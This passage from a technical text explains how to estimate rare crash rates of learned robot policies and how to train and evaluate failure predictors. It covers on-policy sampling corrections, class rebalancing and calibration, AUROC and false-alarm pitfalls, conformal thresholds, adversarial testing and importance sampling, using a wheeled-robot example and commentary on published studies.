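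In this sense, Zhong and colleagues call on-policy estimates biased given the data already held. The first three results are fixed, and further ordinary draws can only dilute their error. On-policy sampling is still unbiased as a method. The opposite start, with one 2 and two 4s, gives an expected average of 3.25, and the average over all possible starts is exactly 3. The Clopper–Pearson bound also remains valid, because its 95% refers to complete collections, not to what happens after a particular start.

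The wheeled robot can also have an unlucky start. If it crashes 12 times in its first 1,000 episodes, the expected estimate after 10,000 episodes is 0.656% instead of 0.595%. In the two-action example, the experimenter could correct the sample because they knew the policy's action probabilities. But the engineers don't know the robot's true crash rate, so they can't tell whether they have been unlucky.

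Robust On-Policy Sampling, the method Zhong and colleagues propose, uses these known probabilities. In principle, it compares how often each action has occurred in each state with how often the policy should choose it, and then makes the underrepresented actions more likely. With camera images or continuous readings, exact counts are impractical because the same state hardly ever occurs twice. The method therefore works with the policy's parameters $\theta_e$, such as the weights of a neural network. It calculates the average gradient

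$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_e}$$

over the $n$ state-action pairs collected so far. A step along $g$ would make the overrepresented actions still more likely. The method goes the other way and chooses the next action with the parameters

$$\theta_b = \theta_e - \alpha\, g,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. It adds the new action to the average and repeats this at every step. The policy under evaluation doesn't change, and the final estimate is still a plain average.

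When the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state and $\alpha$ is very large, the method always takes the most underrepresented action. Zhong and colleagues prove that the mismatch in action frequencies (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence) then shrinks as $1/m^2$ after $m$ visits to a state, compared with $1/m$ for ordinary sampling. In tests on four small problems, including two versions of balancing a pole on a cart, the method estimated the average reward more accurately than ordinary sampling. It also worked when the first 100 episodes came from a slightly different policy, as later actions gradually made up for the difference.

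The strength of the correction needs to be chosen carefully. In the pole-balancing problem with two actions, the largest value of $\alpha$ that Zhong and colleagues tried made the method diverge, although large values worked well in a small grid world.

Corrado and Hanna (2026) report in *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* that the original method also needed about 5,000 samples to reduce the mismatch on tasks such as pole balancing and struggled with continuous actions. Their successor method, PROPS, keeps a separate policy for collecting data and updates it after each small batch. It can also retain data from earlier versions of the main policy and choose new actions so that the combined data match the current version.

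PROPS is a training method of the kind that makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better it does than the policy's average. In Corrado and Hanna's example, two equally likely actions have advantages of 20 and 15. If the better one makes up only 40% of the samples, the estimated update is proportional to $0.4 \times 20 - 0.6 \times 15 = -1$, and training makes the better action less likely. Corrado and Hanna report that PROPS reduces this kind of error and lets policies learn from less data on simulated robot tasks with continuous actions. They also prove that always taking the most underrepresented action eventually gives the right state frequencies. Their proof needs weaker assumptions than earlier work did, but it still requires a finite number of states and actions. Data that improves the training update doesn't necessarily improve an estimate of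 the crash rate, because the two are different quantities.

### Does the gain carry over to rare collisions?

Zhong and colleagues did not test their method on estimating the rate of a rare failure, and the gain there would probably be small. If the deployed robot always takes its most likely action, there are no random action choices for the method to balance. Zhong and colleagues found that the improvement was generally larger for policies that act more randomly, and that it disappeared when most of the noise came from the environment. The method also leaves the selection of rooms as random as before.

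Suppose the robot chooses at random, passing each doorway on the left with probability 20% and on the right with probability 80%. It crashes in 30% of its left passes and 5% of its right passes, which gives an overall crash rate of 10%. Perfect balancing, which fixes the share of left passes at exactly 20%, would remove about 8% of the variance of the overall estimate, as much as running 9% more ordinary episodes. The other 92% comes from which rooms are drawn and whether each pass ends in a crash.

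More generally, let $q$ be the crash chance after a particular choice and $q_{\max}$ its highest value. Balancing the choices can remove at most this share of the variance:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)} \le \frac{q_{\max}-p}{1-p}.$$

If no choice leads to a crash more than 30% of the time, balancing removes less than 30% of the variance. The reduction can be large only if some choice makes a crash nearly certain. That could happen if a particular sequence of random steering errors pushes the robot into the frame. But the method would then have to balance whole sequences in states it rarely visits, and it converges faster only if it visits the same state many times.

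The method also makes episodes depend on one another, since it chooses each action based on earlier ones. The estimate is slightly more accurate, but it loses the guarantee of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which no longer applies. Engineers who still want to use the method could run the whole procedure 20 times from scratch, with 500 episodes each, and calculate the error from the spread of the 20 estimates. For an acceptance test with few crashes, ordinary independent episodes are the better choice.

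## Training a failure predictor on the policy's own states

The 10,000 independent episodes that give a sound estimate of the crash rate are an awkward training set for a failure predictor. Suppose the wheeled robot's predictor has to use the current range scan to estimate the chance of a collision within the next 20 steps. Only about 1,200 of the 1.99 million steps in the log have a positive label, and these come from 60 crashes. Almost all the other steps show the robot crossing an empty floor.

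### Rare states and low average errors

In a plain on-policy log, each state appears as often as the policy visits it, and a competent policy rarely visits dangerous states. For example, if the robot approaches the doorway off centre in 100 of its 500 doorway episodes, and half of these approaches end in a crash, the log contains 50 off-centre approaches that crash, 50 that don't, and 400 other doorway episodes.

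| Steps | Number | Followed by a crash within 20 steps | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-centre approach to a doorway | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Centred approach to a doorway | 8,000 | 0 | About 0% |
| Everything else | 1,981,000 | 200 | 0.01% |
| Whole log | 1,991,000 | 1,200 | 0.06% |

A predictor that outputs 0.01% at every step is wrong by 50 percentage points in the off-centre approaches, where a warning would be most useful. Yet its average error on this log is only 0.05 points, and as a yes-or-no forecast it is correct at 99.94% of steps. Engineers therefore need to measure the error separately for each kind of situation, using the room types and positions in the log.

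The 2,000 off-centre steps come from only 100 separate approaches, so the standard error of the 50% risk is 5 points.

Some dangerous states may be missing from the log. If the robot enters a doorway sideways once in 20,000 episodes, there is a 61% chance that the log contains no example, in which case the predictor has to extrapolate from other states. With the same policy and mix of rooms, a wrong prediction for this state affects only one episode in 20,000. However, a wet floor or a new version of the policy could make the state common, and the error measured on the original log would not reveal the problem.

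Running the same policy for longer adds dangerous and harmless steps in the same proportions. *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving* (Prakash, Behl and colleagues, 2020) reports that such redundant data can make a policy worse. They used DAgger, Ross and colleagues' method of retraining on the policy's own states, to train a policy to drive in simulated dense city traffic. The policy completed 46 of 100 test episodes after the first round but only 36 after the third. Prakash and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing share of ordinary driving, which left too little weight on rare situations such as a pedestrian close to the car.

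They then kept only the states in which the policy's braking differed most from the expert's. This raised the result after the third round to 57, but in unfamiliar weather the number of completed episodes fell from 47 to 27 between the second and third rounds. When they also fixed the size of the training set and removed older expert data to make room, the policy completed 58 episodes in familiar weather and 54 in unfamiliar weather. Plain DAgger's decline did not occur in every case, since a variant that started from noisier expert data showed no steady decline in a new town. The study trained driving policies, but anyone training a failure predictor must also choose what to keep from logs of mostly uneventful driving.

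### Late steps contain only survivors

The robot's crashes happen around step 50, so the positive labels all fall between about step 31 and step 50. Every robot still driving at step 100 has either passed the doorway or never had one in its room. A predictor that receives the step number, or an input that reveals it such as the distance travelled, can learn that the danger ends at step 50. The danger ends there only because the doorway is always in the middle of the room. In a longer building with another doorway at step 150, the predictor might give no warning of a crash at the second doorway.

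Survivors can also differ from the robots that crashed in ways the sensors don't detect. Suppose a route has two identical doorways, and 10% of floors are slippery. At each doorway, a robot has a 50% chance of crashing on a slippery floor and a 2% chance on a dry one. The overall risk at the first doorway is 6.8%. Half of the robots on slippery floors never reach the second doorway, so only 5.4% of the remaining robots are on such floors, and the risk there is 4.6%.

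A prediction of 4.6% is correct for a robot that has just come through the first doorway, but too low for one that starts its run in front of the second doorway. To cover such starts, engineers can begin some training episodes further along the route, as long as they exclude these episodes when calculating the failure rate.

Episode length can also make a predictor look better than it is. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* compares two ways of summing an uncertainty score for robot arms and a mobile robot. Summing from the start of the episode sometimes improved accuracy, but the alarms came very late. In some tasks, failed runs lasted longer than successful ones, so their totals kept growing and the method detected failures mostly by their length. Summing only the most recent steps gave earlier warnings. The wheeled robot's crashed episodes are short, so here a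 running total would tend to flag the safe ones.

### The risk of a state and the risk of an action

The predictor described so far estimates the risk of letting the policy continue. A safety filter that has to choose between actions needs to know the risk of each one. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the chance of a collision if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the policy chooses every action after that. The two kinds of risk are related by

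$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o(s))\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so the sum has only one term, $V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s, \pi(s))$. The log then contains no direct evidence about any other action. Giving the action to the network as an extra input does not solve this. Suppose the action is a steering angle and the network already knows $V^\pi$ perfectly. For any number $c$, the function

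$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = V^\pi(s) + c\,\big(a - \pi(s)\big)$$

fits the log equally well, because the last term is zero in every row. If a larger angle means steering further left, a positive $c$ makes that more dangerous and a negative $c$ makes it safer. More episodes of the same kind cannot settle which is right.

A trained network will still output a number for every steering angle, and relying on that number can be harmful. If the robot steers hard mainly when it is about to hit the door frame, the log will often show hard steering and crashes together. A predictor could learn that hard steering is dangerous, and a filter based on it could then replace an emergency turn with a gentle one. Random action noise helps only for actions close to the policy's usual choice. With a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the log will contain almost no examples of steering 10 degrees away from that choice.

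To measure the risk of another action, engineers can restore a saved state, force that action for one step, and let the policy continue. The share of such runs that crash is an estimate of $Q^\pi(s,a)$. Another way is to predict the next state with a model of the robot and then look up the risk of that state:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s'),$$

provided that $s$ is not itself a collision. For a risk over the next 20 steps, the second factor covers the remaining 19. This method needs an accurate model and a predictor that works in $s'$, which the policy may never have visited.

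Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, tried both kinds of predictor on a simulated four-legged robot. The first rated states and used the simulator's equations to predict the next state, while the second took the state and action directly as input. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the equations no longer matched the robot's motion. The first predictor sometimes forecast a sharp drop in safety when the robot was in little danger, and the second gave better results. The first did better under frequent random disturbances to the actions, which Ju and colleagues attribute to the second predictor's sensitivity to large changes in its action input.

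Some methods use an assumption to rate actions missing from the data. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) monitor a deterministic policy that picks up objects with a robot arm. They collected about 500 simulated runs per task, moving and rotating the objects, adding noise, and pushing the robot towards the edge of its safe region. About 40% of the runs failed. For actions that the runs did not contain, their training rule makes the safety score fall with distance from the action taken in a successful run.

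This rule gives the robot a direction for correcting an unsafe action, and the corrections appear to work. On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 20–25% of disturbed runs without them and in all 50 runs per task with them. However, the rule depends on actions near a successful one being safer than those further away. This is plausible for grasping an object, but a robot facing a pillar can pass it safely on the left or the right, and the average of these two actions leads straight into it.

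### Splitting by episode and layout

Engineers should divide the data into training, validation and test sets before they rebalance or copy any of it. They should keep each episode whole within one set, because neighbouring steps are almost identical. At 0.1 seconds per step, the range scans at steps 37 and 38 are taken a few centimetres apart and have the same label.

Suppose someone randomly assigns 80% of the steps to training and the rest to testing. Each crash has 20 positive steps, and the chance that all 20 end up in the test set is about one in 100 trillion, so every crash in the test set would also appear in the training set. The network could recognise each crash from its neighbouring steps, and its test score would be a poor measure of how well it predicts new crashes.

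Episodes that share a layout must all go into the same set, or the network can memorise which rooms are dangerous. Mirrored copies and runs restarted from a saved state also belong in the same set as the original episode. With 100 layouts, only about five have a doorway, so an 80/20 split leaves about one doorway layout for testing. That is too few to show how the predictor handles new doorways, and the only remedy is to make more layouts.

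Even with a new layout for every episode, a 60/20/20 split of the 60 crashes leaves only 12 for testing. If the predictor detects nine of these, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 43% to 95%. A better test uses another 10,000 ordinary episodes, with about 60 new crashes, none of which are used to train the network, choose its settings or set the alarm threshold.

Published results do not always keep training and test data separate. Ahmed and Begum trained the network that combines their safety measures on 270 runs, 152 safe and 118 unsafe. They report that it correctly classified 99.3% of a set of 270 runs with the same split. These appear to be the same runs, in which case the figure measures how well the network fits its training data. Ahmed and Begum say that a separate table reports results on held-out data, but its error rates of 0.84% and 1.58% are identical to those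 they give for the 270 runs.

### Rebalancing the classes

With 0.06% positive steps, a random training batch of 256 steps contains no positives 86% of the time, so most updates use only safe steps. A common remedy is to draw half of each batch from the positive steps and half from the negative ones. The negatives should be redrawn at random for each batch so that training eventually covers many kinds of safe driving. Repeating the positives helps training, but they still come from the same 60 crashes, and a large network can memorise them.

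Ju and colleagues train the failure predictor while the policy is still learning. They store safe and unsafe steps separately and fill 80% of each batch from the unsafe store. Falls become rarer as the policy improves, so with a single store the predictor would train on a growing share of safe steps and could lose what it had learned about how earlier falls began. The unsafe store keeps those examples, although many come from weaker versions of the policy (discussed in the next section).

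The two classes should also come from the same policy. In *DevGRU*, Han, Kim and Kim (2026) collected real collisions from a wheeled robot that navigates by depth camera. A person first drove the robot through five university buildings, which gave about 10,000 collision-free samples. The researchers trained a first policy on these, let it drive in the same places, and recorded about 10,000 samples of its collisions. For each collision sample, they calculated a path that would have avoided the collision, and used these paths to train a second policy.

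The finished system also has a collision predictor that estimates the risk from a single depth image. Suppose its safe training examples come from the human driver, who keeps to the middle of the corridor, and its dangerous ones come from the first policy, which drifts towards the walls. The predictor can then separate the two classes by distance from the wall, without learning which approaches to a wall end in a collision. To learn that, it would also need examples of the policy driving along a wall without colliding.

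Han and colleagues report no error rates for the predictor on its own, so its quality is hard to judge. On two routes, the path-efficiency score rose from 0.25 for the first policy to 0.49 after training with the collision samples. It reached 0.73 when the robot also corrected its intermediate goals. The collision predictor triggers this correction, so the second improvement reflects both. The collision samples come from the first policy, but the predictor is used with the second.

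### Correcting the probabilities

A predictor trained on balanced data greatly overstates the risk. Suppose the engineers keep each positive step with probability $k_1$ and each negative step with probability $k_0$. For every observation, the odds of a positive label in the training set are then $k_1/k_0$ times the true odds. To undo this, let $q$ be the network's score, $r$ the share of positive steps in the original log, and $r_b$ their share in training. The corrected probability $p$ satisfies

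$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{r/(1-r)}{r_b/(1-r_b)}.$$

For balanced training, $r_b/(1-r_b)$ is 1. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and with $r = 0.06\%$ the calculation is

$$9 \times \frac{0.0006}{0.9994} = 0.0054, \qquad p = \frac{0.0054}{1.0054} = 0.54\%.$$

What looks like a 90% chance of a crash is really a chance of about 0.5%.

| Score after balanced training | Corrected probability |
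|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% |
| 0.9 | 0.54% |
| 0.99 | 5.6% |
| 0.999 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 86% |

If the network ends in a logistic function, the correction amounts to subtracting $\ln(0.9994/0.0006)$, or about 7.4, from the function's input. This does not change the order of the scores.

The correction works only if the sampling within each class was random. Engineers often add extra near misses to the negative examples because these are the hardest to tell from crashes. The factor $k_1/k_0$ then differs between doorways and open rooms, so a single correction is wrong for both. They can instead weight each example in the training loss by one over its probability of selection.

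Ju and colleagues' predictor would need a similar correction before anyone could read its output as a probability. It was trained on data in which 80% of steps were unsafe. If only 1% were naturally unsafe, a predicted 90% risk of falling would correspond to about 2%. Their training loss also multiplies the weight of an unsafe step by 0.95 for each step between it and the fall, which lowers the scores. An exaggerated risk can be acceptable for a filter that only has to react early, but it would be misleading in a safety report.

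The formula also assumes that the scores were accurate for the balanced data, and neural networks are often too confident. Engineers can check this on validation episodes with the natural share of crashes and, if necessary, fit two numbers $a$ and $b$ in

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A value of $b$ below 1 makes extreme scores more moderate. This method, called Platt scaling, fits only two numbers, so it can work with few crashes.

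The final check uses the untouched on-policy episodes. The predicted probabilities over all 1.99 million steps should add up to about 1,200, the expected number of positive steps. A predictor with an average output of 3% would give a total of about 60,000, a sign that the correction is missing. The engineers should then compare predicted and observed risk within a few groups, such as steps with a predicted risk below 1%, from 1% to 10%, and above 10%. The uncertainty in each group depends on the number of separate episodes, so 60 crashes are too few to split into many groups.

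### High scores with mostly false alarms

Papers often summarise a predictor by the area under its ROC curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The share of positive steps does not affect it, even when crashes are extremely rare.

Suppose an alarm detects 95% of the robot's positive steps and goes off at 1% of the negative ones, giving it an AUROC of 0.97. On the log, it gives 1,140 correct alarms and about 19,900 false ones, so only 5% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct at the same detection rate, it would have to go off at no more than 0.06% of the negative steps.

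The effect on the robot also depends on how the false alarms are spread. If each alarm lasts 20 steps, there are about 1,000 separate alarms, or roughly one for every ten episodes. If the false alarms are instead single steps scattered independently, 87% of the safe episodes have at least one. Reports should therefore give the number of false alarms per episode or per hour of driving, along with the share of crashes detected in time.

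A predictor that has learned only to recognise doorways can still have a high AUROC. Suppose it gives a score of 1 to the 10,000 steps before a doorway and 0 to all others. It flags 1,000 of the 1,200 positive steps, and its AUROC is 0.91. But it gives every doorway approach the same score, so it cannot distinguish a crash from a clean pass. Calculating the AUROC on these approaches alone would show this, because the result would be 0.5.

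The share of a failure predictor's alarms that are correct depends on how common unsafe steps are in the test data. Ahmed and Begum report an AUROC of 99.3% for TAIL-Safe, which classified 0.84% of unsafe steps as safe and 1.58% of safe steps as unsafe. About 70% of the steps in their dataset of 270 runs were unsafe, so nearly every alarm was correct. If only 0.06% of steps were positive, as in the wheeled robot's data, the same error rates would mean that fewer than 4% of alarms were correct.

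They also report an expected calibration error of 0.37, which they consider reasonable. This measure groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and how often failure occurred. The paper gives no unit for the figure. If it is a fraction, the predictions are off by 37 percentage points on average, which is very poor. If it is a percentage, they are almost perfectly calibrated. The AUROC can't settle which is right, because it would be the same in both cases.

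Error rates are hard to compare between papers because papers use different names for the same errors. Ju and colleagues call an unsafe episode that the predictor rates as safe a "false positive", while most work on failure prediction calls it a false negative. On flat ground with random pushes, their predictor missed 8% of unsafe episodes and raised false alarms in 7% of safe ones. An alternative modelled on SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoids, missed 17% and raised false alarms in 1.6%. Ju and colleagues' predictor warned 30 steps before the fall on average, compared with 12 for the alternative.

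An early warning is valuable when falls are common. But if only 0.6% of episodes ended in a fall, about 7% of the first predictor's alarms would be correct, compared with 24% for the alternative. These figures are rough. The paper also reports about 62% accuracy for both predictors, which is too low to be consistent with their error rates, so the measures presumably use different definitions.

### Signals from the policy and from the sensors

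A predictor also needs suitable inputs. Many learned policies output a score for each possible action, and uncertainty in those scores might signal danger. Pham and colleagues tested this on their simulated robots, which follow spoken-style instructions through houses. In these tests, a robot that hit an obstacle stopped instead of sliding along it. At each decision, the researchers recorded whether a collision followed within the next three actions. They compared the policy's scores with two other inputs, the clearance measured by depth cameras and a record of places where the robot had already failed to move forward.

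| Signal | AUROC on the main test set | AUROC where the robot had not been stuck before |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's scores | 0.301–0.673 | 0.478–0.645 |
| Clearance from depth images | 0.759–0.832 | 0.714–0.851 |
| Record of blocked positions | 0.862–0.981 | Cannot warn |

The ranges cover six published policies, five of which provided scores for several alternatives. An AUROC below 0.5 means higher scores go with lower risk, so reversing the signal turns 0.301 into 0.699. But the useful direction differed between policies, and for the policy in question depth still did much better, with an AUROC of 0.826.

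The record of blocked positions has the highest AUROC values, mainly because robots often push against the same obstacle repeatedly. One policy had about 300 colliding steps per episode but fewer than four separate contacts. Once a robot is stuck, it is easy to predict that the next push will also fail. Pham and colleagues then used the signals to block risky forward moves. For one policy, blocking moves at known obstacles left the share of successful, collision-free episodes unchanged at 29.1%. Using the depth signal raised it to 39.2%, even though that signal had a lower AUROC (0.811 against 0.891). A test of whether a predictor can prevent a first collision must therefore exclude the steps after that collision.

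Two other results cast doubt on uncertainty as a warning signal. Ahmed and Begum trained five copies of their policy from different random starting points and used their disagreement to predict failure. The AUROC was 0.525, barely better than guessing, because the copies tended to make the same mistake. Prakash and colleagues' policy completed 39 of 100 test episodes when they selected training states by its uncertainty, 50 when they selected by braking error, and 36 without any selection.

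The evidence is more favourable for policies that sample whole sequences of actions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* samples many sequences for the same observation and measures their spread. Across five tasks, this spread alone predicted failure with a balanced accuracy of 0.74 (the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm). The spread between several possible plans may therefore be more informative than the score of a single action.

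The policy's internal state may hold information that its scores do not. Wijmans and colleagues (*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, 2023) found that collisions left a recognisable trace in the memory of simulated agents that navigated without vision. This shows that a policy can register a past collision, which is easier than predicting the next one. Pham and colleagues tested only the policies' outputs, so it remains open whether a predictor trained on internal states would do better.

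### Thresholds from successful runs

When failures are too dangerous or too rare to collect, engineers can set alarm thresholds using successful runs alone. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, does this with two signals. The first is the spread of planned actions. The second is the mismatch between the outputs of a fixed random network and a small network trained to imitate it on observations from successful runs. This mismatch is larger on unfamiliar observations, so a high value indicates that the robot is in a new situation. FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals exceed their thresholds over recent steps.

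The thresholds come from 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. Conformal prediction, the method used to set them, limits the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run under the same conditions. In its simplest form, the threshold is the highest score in $n$ successful runs. A new successful run is equally likely to hold any rank among all $n+1$ runs, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most $1/(n+1)$. This limit is 9% for ten runs and 2% for 50, and lowering it to 1% requires at least 99 runs.

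This guarantee does not cover missed failures. A signal unrelated to failure could satisfy it by almost never raising an alarm. The runs used to set the thresholds must also be separate from those used to train the network. The mismatch is smaller on the training runs, so thresholds set on them are too low. FIPER uses the same runs for both and acknowledges that the guarantee then no longer strictly holds.

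In tests that included unfamiliar conditions, one type of threshold detected 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. A more sensitive type, which the guarantee does not cover, detected 91% but raised false alarms in 35%. The sensitive type is the paper's preferred choice because its alarms come earlier. For a robot that crashes in 0.595% of episodes, however, the sensitive type's rates would mean that fewer than 2% of episodes with an alarm ended in a crash.

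Limiting missed failures requires examples of failure. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), Farid and colleagues trained predictors on both successes and failures and derived upper bounds on missed failures and false alarms in new environments from the same distribution. For a finished predictor, the Clopper–Pearson bound from the previous section gives a similar result with less effort. If the wheeled robot's predictor misses six of 60 crashes in the untouched test episodes, the observed miss rate is 10%, with a 95% upper bound of 19%.

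## Collecting more failures without distorting the rate

The wheeled robot's 10,000 plain episodes contain too few crashes to train a good failure predictor or to explain the rare crashes in open rooms. Engineers can get more crashes from the same computing time by running the robot in situations where it is likely to fail. They can choose these situations however they like if they only want to see how it fails, but to estimate the failure rate as well, they have to know how much more often they drew each situation than the scenario distribution would have, and correct for the difference.

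### Why a search gives no rate

In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained one neural network to make another crash while following a car along a simulated highway. The adversary controlled the acceleration of the car in front, within limits meant to keep its driving plausible, and earned more reward the closer the follower came. It was used against two followers, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. In 100,000 episodes of up to five minutes each, there were 11,243 collisions, all but 16 with the imitation-trained follower. Neither follower had crashed in ten hours each of earlier tests with hand-written manoeuvres, and the imitation-trained one had looked safer because it kept a larger minimum gap.

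The length of the tests explains part of this contrast. Ten hours is only 120 five-minute episodes, and having no crashes in 120 episodes is compatible with a crash rate of up to 2.5%.

The imitation-trained follower crashed in 22% of 50,000 episodes in which an adversary tried to cause collisions, but this is not its crash rate on a highway. The share ranged from 13% to 32% depending on the speeds that Kuutti and colleagues allowed the front car. It also depended on how long the adversary had been learning, since the first collision came after 245 to 1,031 episodes on average. A longer search would probably have given a higher share with the same follower. Estimating a highway crash rate from these collisions would require the probability that an ordinary driver brakes and accelerates as the front car did, which the study doesn't define.

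The collisions are also a poor sample of the ways the follower can fail. Each training run of the adversary tended to settle on a single strategy, which differed between runs. In one run, the front car alternated between high and low speeds and braked hard when the follower was accelerating towards it. In another, it first slowed both cars down, then sped up and braked. The collisions did reveal a real flaw in the imitation-trained follower, which kept accelerating to close a gap of more than two seconds even while the car in front was braking. An engineer can fix that flaw without knowing how common it is. But a thousand collisions from one run may all show the same flaw, so several short searches from different random seeds are more useful for diagnosis than one long search.

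### Weighting the starting situations

Importance sampling keeps the extra failures and recovers the rate. Let $x$ be a starting situation, $\rho(x)$ its probability under the scenario distribution, and $f(x)$ the chance that an episode from there ends in a crash. The engineers draw situations from another distribution $q$, usually called the proposal, and give each episode the importance weight

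$$w(x) = \frac{\rho(x)}{q(x)}.$$

With $C_i = 1$ for a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the average of the weighted outcomes:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,C_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat p] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{\rho(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x \rho(x) f(x) = p.$$

The proposal cancels out. This works for any $q$ that gives a positive probability to every situation in which a crash is possible.

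Take the earlier example in which half of the wheeled robot's rooms have a doorway and the raw crash rate is 5.05%. Doorway episodes are now ten times as common as they should be, so their weight is $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$. Open rooms have a weight of $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$. The weighted average is

$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 1.9 \times 0.1\% = 0.595\%,$$

which is the true rate. How precise the estimate is depends on its variance,

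$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_x \frac{\rho(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)} - p^2\right).$$

The half-and-half design has 2.6 times less variance than plain sampling, so the engineers need 2.6 times fewer episodes for the same precision. The table compares five designs with 10,000 episodes each.

| Share of doorways drawn | Weight of doorway / open room | Expected crashes | Average estimate | Relative standard error |
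|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (plain) | 1 / 1 | 60 | 0.595% | 13% |
| 34% | 0.15 / 1.45 | 351 | 0.595% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 0.1 / 1.9 | 505 | 0.595% | 8.0% |
| 95% | 0.05 / 19 | 951 | 0.595% | 23% |
| 100% | 0.05 / never drawn | 1,000 | 0.500% | 3.0% |

Collecting more crashes doesn't always improve the estimate. When 95% of episodes take place in doorways, the log has 16 times as many crashes as the plain log, but the estimate is less precise. This is because only 500 episodes take place in open rooms, where the robot crashes about once in 1,000 runs and each crash has a weight of 19.

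The design in the last row is the dangerous one because the crashes it misses can't be detected from the recorded outcomes. Leaving out the open rooms loses 16% of the failure probability, yet this design has the most crashes and the smallest standard error of all.

### Learning where to look from weaker versions

In the robot example, the engineers already know that doorways are dangerous. For many policies, nobody knows which situations to oversample, and the policy fails too rarely for engineers to find out from its failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind proposed learning this from earlier checkpoints of the same policy, which fail more often, and gave an early demonstration on learned controllers.

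The experiments used a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated racing car that had to avoid the walls of randomly generated tracks. After training on fewer than 300,000 episodes, the humanoid typically fell once in 110,000. A predictor trained only on episodes from the finished policy would have had just a handful of falls to learn from, even with as many episodes as the policy's training had used.

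Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on episodes recorded during the policy's training, leaving out the beginning, when the policy failed constantly. The predictor estimated the chance of failure from the starting situation, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the policy was using. To apply it to the finished policy, they set the progress input to the end of training. The predictor needed no episodes beyond those the policy's training had already produced.

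Such a predictor may get the overall level of risk wrong, since it has hardly any failures from the final policy. But suppose that the true risk is $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ describes how hard the situation is and $h$ how failure-prone checkpoint $\theta$ is. Weaker checkpoints supply many examples for learning $g$. An error in $h$ multiplies every score by the same number, so it changes neither the ranking of the situations nor how often the method samples each one relative to the others.

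To find a failure, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 humanoid poses at random, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. The humanoid took 33 episodes to fail, compared with 110,000 under plain sampling (medians over five policies). The car took 5, compared with 1,000. The humanoid search took six minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours under plain sampling. They also tried rerunning the starting poses that had caused falls during training. That was often much faster than plain sampling, but in one case it found no failure, since a policy can learn to handle those poses and still fall from others.

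For the failure rate, always choosing the highest score would not do, because most situations would have no chance of selection. Instead, they drew a situation from the ordinary distribution and accepted it with probability $\hat f(x)^\alpha$, where $\hat f$ is the predicted risk. They ran the policy only from accepted situations. The weights follow from the acceptance rule:

$$w(x) = \frac{Z}{\hat f(x)^\alpha}, \qquad Z = \text{average of } \hat f(x)^\alpha \text{ over ordinary draws}.$$

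Computing $Z$ needs many draws but no episodes, only calls to the predictor, so it is cheap.

The best exponent is $\alpha = 1/2$. It may seem more natural to sample in proportion to the risk itself, with $\alpha = 1$. To see why this is a mistake, assume that the predictor is perfect and positive everywhere. The sum in the variance formula then becomes a product of two averages over the scenario distribution:

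$$\sum_x \frac{\rho(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)} = \mathbb{E}_\rho\big[f^{\alpha}\big]\;\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[f^{1-\alpha}\big].$$

Plain sampling ($\alpha = 0$) gives a product of $1 \times p$. Sampling in proportion to risk ($\alpha = 1$) gives $p \times 1$, so it is no more precise than plain sampling. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product is smallest at $\alpha = 1/2$, where it equals $\mathbb{E}_\rho[f^{1/2}]^2$. Uesato and colleagues prove that no other proposal of any form does better.

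A doorway is 100 times as dangerous for the wheeled robot as an open room, so the square root makes it ten times as likely to be accepted, which gives the design in the table with 34% doorways. Sampling in proportion to risk would give 84% doorways and a relative error of 13%, the same as plain sampling. The square root leaves enough episodes in the safer rooms to measure their small contribution to the failure rate. If the starting situation determined the outcome, every $f(x)$ would be 0 or 1, so taking the square root would change nothing and the ideal proposal would contain only failures.

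An imperfect predictor may call for a different exponent, larger if the predictor overestimates the risk and smaller if it underestimates it.

Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value 95% of the time took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to account for all the kinds of failure.

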